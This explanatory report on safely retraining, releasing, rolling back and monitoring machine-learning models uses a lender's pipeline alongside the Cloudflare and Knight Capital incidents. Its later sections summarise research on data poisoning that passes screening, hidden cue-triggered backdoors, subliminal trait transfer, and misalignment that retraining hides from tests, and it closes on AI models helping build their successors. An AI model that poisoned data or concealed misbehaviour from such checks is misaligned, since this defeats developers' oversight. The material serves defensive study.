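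According to Cloudflare (2025), an engineer's change to database permissions on 18 November caused the query that generated the model's feature file to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the network's software could handle up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Websites began to show error pages at about 11:20 UTC.

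The automatic regeneration made the fault harder to diagnose. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page coincidentally went down too, and staff at first suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the software from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an old, working one. Everything was back to normal at 17:06.

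Some customers were on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, websites that blocked bots turned away many real visitors. A check for identical scores would have caught this, but a limit on crashes would not have.

Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare already released software in several stages with automatic reversal, but did not apply that process to this file. Cloudflare (2026) reports that it now releases such files gradually too. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. If it has no old file, it lets traffic through without the bot check.

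A retraining pipeline can easily have the same gap if the lender releases each new model in stages but lets changes to its schema, acceptance cut-off or list of postcodes take effect everywhere at once. Any file that can change a decision should go through the same stages as the model.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

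Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

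In July 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to a few servers at a time, but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

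The programme opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before the market opened.

After the opening at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. Staff saw large positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit could not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

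Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

| Result after about 45 minutes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that started it | 212 |
| Trades | Over 4 million, in 154 shares |
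| Shares traded | Over 397 million |
| Unwanted purchases | About $3.5 billion, in 80 shares |
| Unwanted sales | About $3.15 billion, in 74 shares |
| Final loss | Over $460 million |

That loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the fault. In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule described earlier, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

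#### What went wrong with the release

Knight released its new code in stages, but the stages tested very little. The programme that used the code did not open until 1 August, so the servers that received it in July had presumably handled none of the orders it was written for. A stage provides evidence only if the new version does its real work then and somebody looks at the results.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the servers could have prevented the loss. In a pipeline, software can do this check by comparing the fingerprint of the model on each server with that of the expected version. It can then take out of service any server whose model does not match. The signature check described earlier is not enough, because a retired model still has a valid signature. The servers also need a current list of the versions they may run.

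### Reversing a release

Knight's technicians made matters worse by restoring the old code but not the old meaning of the flag. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends recording everything a deployed model depends on, including its variable definitions and data transformations, and rolling all of it back together.

The lender could repeat Knight's mistake with a single field. Suppose code 3 in the employment field meant "retired" until an engineer reassigned it to "gig worker" for the new model. If the lender restores only the old model, that model will treat gig workers as retired. Restoring a model can also require restoring its cut-off. If the lender lowered its limit on estimated default risk from 5% to 4.5% to suit the new model, it needs to return to 5% when it restores the old one.

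Some changes cannot be undone in this way, for instance when a credit bureau has stopped supplying a score that the earlier model needs. A release record should therefore state which earlier versions still work with current data. If none do, the lender needs another fallback before it releases the new model.

#### Stopping the pipeline first

A rollback does not last if the pipeline soon replaces the restored model with another faulty one. Cloudflare had to stop producing new files before it sent out the old one, because the next bad file could have arrived within five minutes. At the lender, a rollback should likewise suspend automatic releases.

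Sadeghian and colleagues make the length of the suspension depend on what caused the rollback. If the cause was corrupted data, retraining stays suspended until 200 cases in a row are clean or a long waiting period ends. If the successor was simply worse, the wait is shorter, and the system can end it early when the restored model is also failing badly. In a follow-up test, this approach resumed retraining after corruption in a case where a single fixed waiting period did not. Since rollbacks should be rare, the lender might prefer that an employee end every suspension.

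#### How far to go back

Automatic rollback usually restores the previous model, which is right if the fault began with the latest release. But if a data feed has been getting worse for 12 weeks, the last 12 models may all have been trained on bad data. The lender should then go back to the last version trained before the fault, or to the reference model if it doesn't know when the fault began.

Restoring an earlier model does not undo the decisions made by the faulty model that replaced it. The lender can use its log to find everyone the faulty model assessed, score them again with the restored model and write to those who were wrongly rejected. It can also mark the loans that the faulty model wrongly approved, so that staff can watch them for early signs of trouble.

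When a firm doesn't understand a fault, it is safest to stop the system with the kill function and investigate afterwards. The SEC noted that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. That guidance has to exist beforehand, because a technician is unlikely to shut down a broker's trading on their own authority.

### Retiring a model

Power Peg would have been harmless if Knight had deleted it in 2003. A pipeline that replaces its model every week retires 52 models a year, so it has many more chances to leave something behind. OSFI expects model retirement to follow a set process with four elements, which the table applies to the lender.

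| What OSFI expects | What the lender would do |
|---|---|
| Alert everyone with an interest in the model | Notify each team whose software uses the score before the switch |
| Keep the model and its documents for a set period, as a benchmark or fallback | Keep the predecessor and the reference model ready for use, and store the others in an archive |
| Decide what else third-party models require | End data feeds, licences and the supplier's access |
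| Watch for effects on other systems | Look for programs that still request the old model |

The lender needs to archive every old version to explain past decisions, but it should be able to put only two or three of them back into service as fallbacks. The archive should be on a separate system that the live servers cannot load models from.

#### Removing what depends on it

Other programs often rely on a model without the model's owners knowing. The lender's collections team may use the same risk score to decide which late borrowers to phone first. If the team's software requests version 31 by number, it will fail when the lender deletes that version, or keep using an old model if the lender doesn't. Programs should request "the current model" instead. Before deleting a version, the lender can switch it off for two weeks to see what breaks, because switching it back on is easy.

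Variables are harder to retire than models. *FORTE* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, explains that a company can stop collecting a variable only when no model uses it, and lists coordination between models as one reason removals stall. If the lender's current model drops a credit bureau's score but the reference model still needs it, the lender must keep paying for the score or give up the reference model as a fallback.

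A supplier may also retire a model on its own schedule. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. If the lender uses one of these models to check changes to its training code, it should test a replacement as soon as the notice arrives. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but this doesn't guarantee that customers can keep using them.

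#### Automatic retirement

People tend to forget to retire old models. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) reports that many older models received no traffic but still took up memory, which could slow the service or crash it. Uber let owners set an expiry period. If nobody used a model for that long, software warned the owners and retired it.

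Under a rule based on use, the software would eventually delete the lender's fallbacks, because they receive no traffic until something goes wrong. The lender should exempt its fallbacks by name, along with any model it uses only once a year.

Automatic deletion can also remove things that are still in use. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a clean-up task meant to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked Cloudflare to remove. The task left one value in its request blank, so the database returned all the customers' blocks. Over the next 50 minutes, the task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks, and the websites behind them became unreachable.

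An engineer stopped the task before it reached the rest, but the outage lasted over six hours. Many customers could restore their addresses themselves. About 300 blocks took longest to restore because the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. The company had introduced the task to replace a risky manual process. It now plans a circuit breaker that stops changes that are too fast or too broad.

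The lender's pipeline retires one model a week, so its software should block the deletion of a second model in the same week unless an employee consents. It should also block the deletion of any model used for a decision in the last 30 days.

### Keeping a fallback that works

A fallback model gets worse while it is unused. Its training data age, so it misses changes that its successors have learned. Its inputs change when engineers rename fields or suppliers revise their scores. An upgrade may also remove software it needs. These problems should have little effect on the lender's previous model, which is only a week old, but the reference model may be six months old.

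The cheapest remedy is to keep running the fallback on live applications without using its decisions. Missing fields then show up the same day, and the lender can see how far the fallback's decisions have diverged from the current model's. This costs little for boosted trees but could be expensive for a large neural network. Google notes that keeping two complete systems ready, so that rolling back only requires redirecting traffic, takes twice the resources.

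#### Rehearsing the rollback

A silent run tests the model but not the switch, so the lender should also practise the whole procedure, perhaps once a quarter:

1. An employee who did not build the pipeline starts the rollback from the written instructions, during a quiet hour.
2. The fallback takes over a small share of real decisions, with its own settings and cut-off.
3. Software checks that it gives the expected scores on 1,000 stored applications and that every server is running the right version.
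4. The team tries to release a new successor and confirms that the suspension blocks it.
5. The team records how long each step took and restores the current model.

The lender replaces the guess in the exposure formula with the measured time. If a rollback that was supposed to take ten minutes takes two hours, the lender needs smaller stages or a better procedure.

Rehearsals can also be risky. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend with made-up data, and one trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The last step of any rehearsal should be to check that the real models and data are back in use.

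Staff also need access to the controls during a failure. In November 2025 many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on the network that had failed. Cloudflare's own security systems also slowed its engineers. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using it on 7 April 2026. The lender should make sure its rollback command works when the pipeline is down.

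#### When a simple rule is safer

An older model is a poor fallback if it needs the same broken data feed as the current one. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the payment company Trustly handles this problem in its fraud checks, which use data from thousands of banks' systems that may fail at any time.

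Trustly trains spare models that each leave out one group of inputs. If a group becomes unavailable, the spare trained without it takes over. If neither the main model nor any spare can be reached, a small risk model built into the main application makes the decision. Trustly measured how well each version detected fraud, using a score suited to rare events. The worst spare scored about 9% below the main model, and the built-in model about 58% below. Less than 0.00001% of transactions reached the built-in model.

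Covering every combination of failures takes six spare models for three groups of inputs and 30 for five. Polleti and colleagues suggest keeping only the spares that perform noticeably better than the alternatives. For the lender, that might be one spare without the credit bureau's data and one without bank-account data.

A simple rule is better when nobody knows what is wrong, when the recent models may all share the fault, or when the older models no longer work with current data. The lender might approve only existing customers who have fully repaid an earlier loan and want to borrow less than £2,000, and send everyone else to a loan officer. An employee can check such a rule by reading it, and it depends on two facts from the lender's records.

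The rule would cause delays if it stayed in place for long. If a quarter of the 2,000 weekly applicants qualified, officers would have to decide the other 1,500 applications. At half an hour each, that is 750 hours, or a full week's work for 20 people. A lender with five loan officers would have to make applicants wait, which is still better than lending on scores it cannot trust. It should tell applicants about the delay and use the time to get a tested model back into service.

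## Watching for drift and for feedback from the models' own decisions

Staged release and rollback deal with faults that show up within days. Slower problems can persist through dozens of successor models, even when each one passes the gate and enters service normally. The lender's applicants may change, its borrowers may start to repay less often, or its own decisions may distort the data it trains on. To notice these problems, the lender has to watch the whole series of models as well as the latest one.

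### What to monitor

| What the lender watches | Example of a warning | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Twice as many applicants leave their income blank | Same day |
| Outputs | The average estimated default risk rises from 4% to 5% in a month | Same day |
| Overrides | Loan officers reverse 8% of the model's refusals, up from 3% | Within days |
| The pipeline's own record | Retraining starts three times in a week, or the gate rejects four successors in a row | Within weeks |
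| Outcomes | March's borrowers default more often than the model estimated | After a year |

Overrides are easy to neglect, but they are worth counting because loan officers notice things that aren't in the model's data, such as a run of forged payslips. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve asks banks to monitor changes in products, customers, data and markets, but it does not mention overrides, which the 2011 guidance covered.

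The pipeline's own record can also look too good. If the gate normally rejects about four successors a year and the results are independent, the chance of a year with no rejections is under 2%. The true chance is higher because successive models share nearly all their training data and tend to pass or fail together. Even so, a year without a rejection is a good reason to plant a fault and check that the gate catches it.

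### Measuring a change in the applicants

Banks usually measure drift in their inputs with the population stability index (PSI). du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define it as

PSI = Σ (*P*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × ln(*P*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ),

where *q*ⱼ is the share of people in group *j* when the bank built the model and *P*ⱼ is the share now. The index is zero if nothing has changed. The table calculates it for the ages of the lender's applicants after an advertising campaign.

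| Age | Share when built | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| 30 to 49 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| 50 and over | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. By this rule, the lender's PSI of 0.13 means a small change.

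The rule is the same for any sample size and number of groups. If the lender sorted 100 applicants into ten equal groups, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time, but with 2,000 applicants it almost never would. The PSI also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the two periods, as when "gig worker" first appears in the employment field.

Standard significance tests have the opposite problem with large samples. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this change statistically significant, although hardly any lender would care about it.

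As with the model's outputs, the lender should compare this week's applicants with those from the time of the reference model, not with last week's. If the share under 30 rose evenly from 20% to 35% over a year, comparing each week with the previous one would give a PSI of about 0.00005, far below normal variation.

A high PSI does not show what caused it. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new credit company that looks up everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. Each lookup counts as a credit enquiry, so a model that treats recent enquiries as a sign of risk will rate everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. A model can also become less accurate while the PSI stays low, if the same kinds of people become more likely to default.

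The lender should calculate the index for each variable as well as for the estimated risk. Younger applicants might raise the average estimate while higher incomes lower it, so the average could stay at 4% even though the model is scoring a very different population.

### Results that arrive a year late

The lender needs a year to judge whether a loan has defaulted, so the pipeline releases 52 successors before one model's results are complete. The lender makes another 52,000 loans in that time, and any fault the successors inherited affects all of those loans.

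The lender can get some evidence sooner by comparing loans at the same age. For example, it can compare how many of this January's loans defaulted within six months with how many of last January's did. It can also use late payments as an early proxy for default. Suppose 5% of new borrowers fall 30 days behind in their first three months, and these borrowers later account for half of all defaults. If that 5% rises to 7%, the lender has a warning after 13 successors instead of 52.

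The proxy works only while it still predicts default. If the lender starts collecting the first payments automatically from borrowers' bank accounts, fewer people will miss them, but just as many may default later. The lender should also keep the proxy out of training. If the pipeline trained its models to predict early lateness, they would give good scores to borrowers who make three payments and then stop, and the proxy would improve while defaults rose.

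Comparing the weekly models' estimates with those of the reference model, which already runs silently as a fallback, also gives early evidence of problems. A growing gap means that something has changed, but it doesn't show which model is wrong. If all the models depend on the same faulty data feed, the gap may not grow at all.

The comparison becomes more useful once the labels arrive, because the lender can then score a year of loans with both the reference model and the weekly models that were in service. If the reference model predicted defaults just as well, a year of retraining has brought no benefit, and the lender might retrain less often.

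### Learning only from accepted applicants

Even complete labels cover only the applicants the lender approved, because it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Each model's decisions therefore determine which cases later models can learn from.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have refused.

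| Applications | Number | Share that went bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the normal way | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

A model that Monedo tested only on its accepted customers would have looked much better than it was. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from accepted customers, the estimate typically missed the AUC on the random group by about 12 points. The lender's gate allows a loss of at most half a point, and its holdout contains only accepted customers.

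The error can be even larger in a system that keeps retraining. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that accepted the applicants its model rated safest, added their outcomes to its training data and retrained, across 500 rounds. The estimated share of the model's chosen loans that would go bad was about 1.4% when it was tested on accepted applicants, but about 21% when it was tested on a representative sample.

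Retraining cannot correct a mistake about people the lender no longer accepts. Suppose a successor model wrongly rates all students as high risk and the lender stops lending to them. The pipeline trains on three years of labelled loans, the newest of which are a year old, so four years later its training data will contain no students. Every later model will have to guess their risk, and the lender will have no repayments or defaults to check the guess against.

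#### Estimating the missing outcomes

Kozodoi and colleagues also tested a way to include refused applicants in the evaluation. Their method gives each one a random outcome, using an existing model's risk estimate as the probability of default. It then scores the new model on all applicants, repeats both steps many times and averages the results. This cut the typical error in the AUC from about 12 points to about 1.

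Training on inferred outcomes helped much less. The best method raised the AUC on the random group from 0.798 to 0.817, and several others made the model worse. The lender would do better to correct its gate first.

Such estimates still depend on how an earlier model rated the people it refused. They also become less accurate when loan officers overrule the model for reasons missing from the data. Lenders can only confirm whether such applicants would repay by actually lending to them.

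### When predictions change the outcome

A lender's decisions can also change how its borrowers behave. If the lender charges people more interest because a model rates them as risky, the higher payments make some of them default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the data that arise when the lender uses that model. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that it brings about:

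PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), for cases *Z* drawn from *D*(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on a single case. Perdomo and colleagues define two targets:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this model brings about. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, so that no other model would do better on the data that the other model would itself bring about.

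A stable model need not be optimal, and an optimal one need not be stable.

#### A one-variable example

Suppose the lender's model is a single number, the estimated default rate θ, and the lender charges more interest when θ is higher. Without the extra interest, 3% of borrowers would default. With it, the actual rate is

default rate = 3% + 0.25 × θ.

The lender trained the first model before it began charging for risk, and that model has θ = 3%. Once it is in use, 3.75% of borrowers default. Retraining sets θ to 3.75%, interest rises, and the default rate becomes 3.94%. The next two rounds give 3.98% and then almost exactly 4%. At 4%, retraining changes nothing because 3% + 0.25 × 4% = 4%.

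The 4% model is stable, and the lender's monitoring would show that its estimates match outcomes perfectly. But comparing the two cannot reveal that the higher interest is causing a quarter of the defaults.

If ℓ is the squared error, the optimal model in this example sets θ to zero. The lender then charges nothing extra, 3% of borrowers default, and the average squared error is 0.030, compared with 0.038 for the stable model. The optimal model is badly calibrated, though, and the lender might lose money by using it. Minimising performative risk is therefore sensible only if the error measure reflects what the lender and its borrowers care about.

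#### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters, γ is the least that the error function curves as the parameters change, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the lender's example, γ and β are both 2, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. With ε = 0.25, the distance falls by three quarters each round. If ε were 1.1, the estimates would go from 3% to 6.3% to 9.9% and keep rising.

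Retraining can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. Suppose the lender phones borrowers in any town that the model rates as risky, and the calls prevent nearly all defaults there. The next model rates the town as safe, so the calls stop and defaults return. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example of this in which the estimate alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

The theorem is only a rough guide for a real lender. It requires an error function that curves enough in every direction, which boosted trees do not have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so that the theory can cover more complicated models. The original theory also assumes that a given model always leads to the same data, but changes in interest rates and unemployment also affect a lender's data.

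Late labels slow the feedback loop. The lender retrains every week, but a change in its interest charges affects the labels only after a year. The four rounds in the example would therefore take at least four years, and longer with a three-year training window.

Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can also be far apart. For example, suppose a patient has a 50% risk of a stroke without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. Retraining could settle on an estimate of 30%, which would appear correct because doctors would respond with milder treatment that left the patient's actual risk at 30%.

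### Keeping some people outside the model's influence

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions without the model. The lender can accept a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and use their repayment records to check and train its models. In medicine, where a risk score guides treatment, the equivalent is a group of patients whose doctors do not see the score.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies how large such a group should be. The paper calls the group a holdout set, but unlike the gate's holdout, it is used to train the new model. The main example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents many cases. A new model trained on these women's outcomes would underestimate their risk without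 aspirin, and doctors relying on it might withhold the drug.

Women in the untouched group still get ordinary care, but without the score, fewer of those who would benefit from aspirin receive it. If the group is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone else. Using synthetic data that resembled the original study, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated that the best size was about 10,300 women by one method and 13,300 by another. When they were unsure, they preferred a group slightly too large, because the harm rises faster if it is too small. The best size grows more slowly than the population, so a national health service needs a smaller share of its patients in the group than a single hospital does.

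#### What it would cost the lender

The lender refuses about 1,000 applicants a week. If it accepted a random 1% of them, it would make 520 extra loans a year. Suppose the average loan is £10,000, 20% of these borrowers default and the lender loses 60% of each defaulted loan. The cost would be

520 × 20% × £6,000 = £624,000

a year, less the interest that the other borrowers pay. For this the lender could estimate the default rate among refused applicants to within about 3.4 percentage points. That is enough to tell whether its models are badly wrong about these people as a whole, but not whether they are wrong about students in particular.

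When the lender uses these loans to test a model, it must count each one 100 times, because each stands for 100 refused applicants. It must also record who entered the group by chance, and must not let the pipeline choose them. Otherwise the group would gradually fill with people the model already considered nearly acceptable.

The lender can use a similar group to measure the effect of its prices. If it offered a random 1% of its accepted applicants the standard interest rate, whatever their estimated risk, it could compare their defaults with those of similar borrowers who paid more. In the one-variable example, this comparison would reveal the extra defaults that ordinary monitoring cannot detect.

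#### Ethical limits

A lender can test its model by approving some applicants the model would reject, but a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the lender. The lender should therefore leave anyone who fails a basic affordability check out of the test, although it will then learn nothing about them. It could also limit the test to applicants just below the cut-off, or lend them less. Both would reduce the harm, but the lender would learn less about everyone else. Refusing good applicants at random would be much harder to justify and would produce no labels.

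Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that in many circumstances it is unethical not to have an untouched group, because every alternative spreads the model's errors across the whole population. Their argument is strongest when the score changes often and has a large effect on treatment. It is weaker if withholding the score could lead to a patient's death, because the patients who could be harmed are not the ones who benefit. An ethics committee or someone else outside the modelling team should approve the group and set conditions for ending it early.

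### Faults that pass from one generation to the next

The lender's models learn from real repayments, even if the selection of borrowers is biased. In other pipelines, a model writes or labels the training data for its successor. The lender would come close to this if it trained on outcomes an earlier model predicted for refused applicants, because the next model would learn from those predictions as if they were real outcomes.

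#### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of models learns from the output of the last (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*). According to a summary in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), they found that errors first build up and move the model away from the real data, and that rare cases later disappear for good.

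A rare case can vanish from the training data by chance. Suppose one customer letter in 1,000 concerns a bereavement, and a model writes 1,000 letters to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces the real proportions perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the letters concerns a bereavement (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If that happens, a successor that learns only from those letters cannot recover the subject, and neither can the models after it.

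Much of the later debate is about mixing in real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that in linear models, the error keeps growing if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, but stays below a fixed limit if the pipeline keeps the original data and adds to them. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the positive result to a wider class of models, even when real data become a vanishing share of the total, but also constructs cases in which the same approach fails arbitrarily fast.

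The most recent work is more cautious. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers need to add more human data than earlier studies implied, and that a small, fixed share is not enough. Part of the disagreement comes from how collapse is defined. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts a model as collapsed only if its error grows without limit, so a model that had permanently forgotten bereavements might not count. A firm that cares about rare cases should test its models on them directly.

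The safest policy is to keep the original real data, label every generated example as generated, and never let generated data replace real data. A rolling window, such as the lender's three-year window, automatically discards old data. This is acceptable while new repayments keep arriving, but it would be risky in a pipeline whose new data came mostly from its own models.

#### Traits hidden in ordinary data

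Generated data can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists, which did not mention cats. The second model sometimes showed the same enthusiasm for cats in conversation.

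The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, the risk may be lower for pipelines that retrain all the parameters. However, Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that training works.

A trait can pass between the two models only if they start from the same base model. A pipeline in which a model generates data for its own next version easily meets this condition. Nobody appears to have shown the effect in decision trees like the lender's.

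#### Data that pass screening

Developers usually screen training data for harmful content, but two studies from late 2026 show that this screening has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that an AI model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a screen similar to those Anthropic uses and still made a small research model misbehave.

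Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a poisoned set more effective. The poisoned set had little effect on its own, but after the researchers added clean data of the same kind, the model learned to behave differently in response to a certain cue. In a test with a harmless trait, the model never answered in German after training on the poisoned set alone. With enough clean data added, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that contained the cue and behaved normally on other prompts.

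A pipeline that approves each batch of data separately could therefore miss a problem that arises only when it combines them. Diluting a doubtful batch with good data does not fix it. The developer has to test the model trained on the full mixture, and record where each batch came from so that it can remove a batch and retrain.

### When a warning should stop retraining

The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests that a bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when its performance departs from what the bank expected. That advice is sensible if people first look for the cause. A pipeline that retrains after every warning skips that step, and the new model may stop the warning without fixing its cause.

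Suppose one region's incomes start arriving in pence. The data check should catch this, but if it doesn't, the model's estimates for that region will be far too low. As labels with the wrong incomes accumulate, later models will learn that an income of 3,000,000 is ordinary there. The estimates will look normal again and the alerts will stop. When somebody repairs the feed, every applicant in the region will seem to have almost no income.

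Retraining can hide a fault in a language model too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model that had learned to misbehave generally after training on insecure computer code. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it gave bad answers to only 0.1% of the standard test questions, so a gate that used only those questions would have passed it. But it still misbehaved on some of the same questions when the instructions resembled those in the original training.

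Signs of drift may appear inside a model before tests detect misbehaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models trained on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. When 5% of the data were incorrect, a pattern of internal activity linked to misbehaviour appeared, though the models still scored 0% on tests for misbehaviour. They began to misbehave only when the incorrect share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. An alarm based on such a pattern should stop the pipeline, because more training could lower the misbehaviour score again without removing the cause.

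The lender could sort its warnings as follows.

| Sign | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants changes gradually and the data checks pass | Retrain | The model needs newer examples |
| Defaults rise among both normal and randomly accepted borrowers | Retrain, and tell the risk team | The world has probably changed |
| A field changes scale or is suddenly missing | Halt | New models would learn the fault |
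| The recorded default rate jumps after a change in law or debt collection | Halt | The labels may no longer mean the same thing |
| Estimates for one group swing up and down between successors | Halt | The models may be reacting to their own effects |
| Randomly accepted borrowers do much better or worse than estimated, but normal borrowers do not | Halt | Selective labels are misleading the models |
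| Nobody can trace where a batch of training data came from | Halt | Screening alone cannot show that it is safe |
| Retraining clears an alert that nobody has explained | Halt | The fault may still be there |

The last row requires the pipeline to keep an alert open until an employee records a cause, even if the measurement returns to normal. The lender should also keep the data and the model from the time of the alert, because the next retraining may remove the evidence.

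When the pipeline is halted, the model in service gets older while people investigate. This matters little for the lender, because a two-week pause leaves out two of 156 weeks of training data. A shop that adds thousands of products a day can't wait that long, so it needs staff who are ready to investigate at once, or a simpler model that can take over during the investigation.

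## AI developers whose models help build their successors

The lender's pipeline repeats a procedure that people designed, and every successor predicts the same thing as its predecessor. Companies that develop large language models are automating much more than that. Their models write code, run experiments and monitor training runs, including those that produce their successors. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how this could lead to what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point.

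### How much of the work the models do

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished unaided | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | 1 | About 2, October 2026 |

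The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models rated the extent to which it had led each piece of work. These ratings may be too high, since language models tend to favour work that resembles their own. The steep rise over six months is therefore better evidence than the exact level.

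The 46% success rate in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that researchers chose to hand to agents. If researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the rate will understate the progress. The rate also averages over very different kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

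An agent with a 46% success rate still leaves a lot for people to do. If failures were independent, it would finish a project of five such tasks without help only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). Longer tasks need more help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

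#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evaluation organisation METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them.

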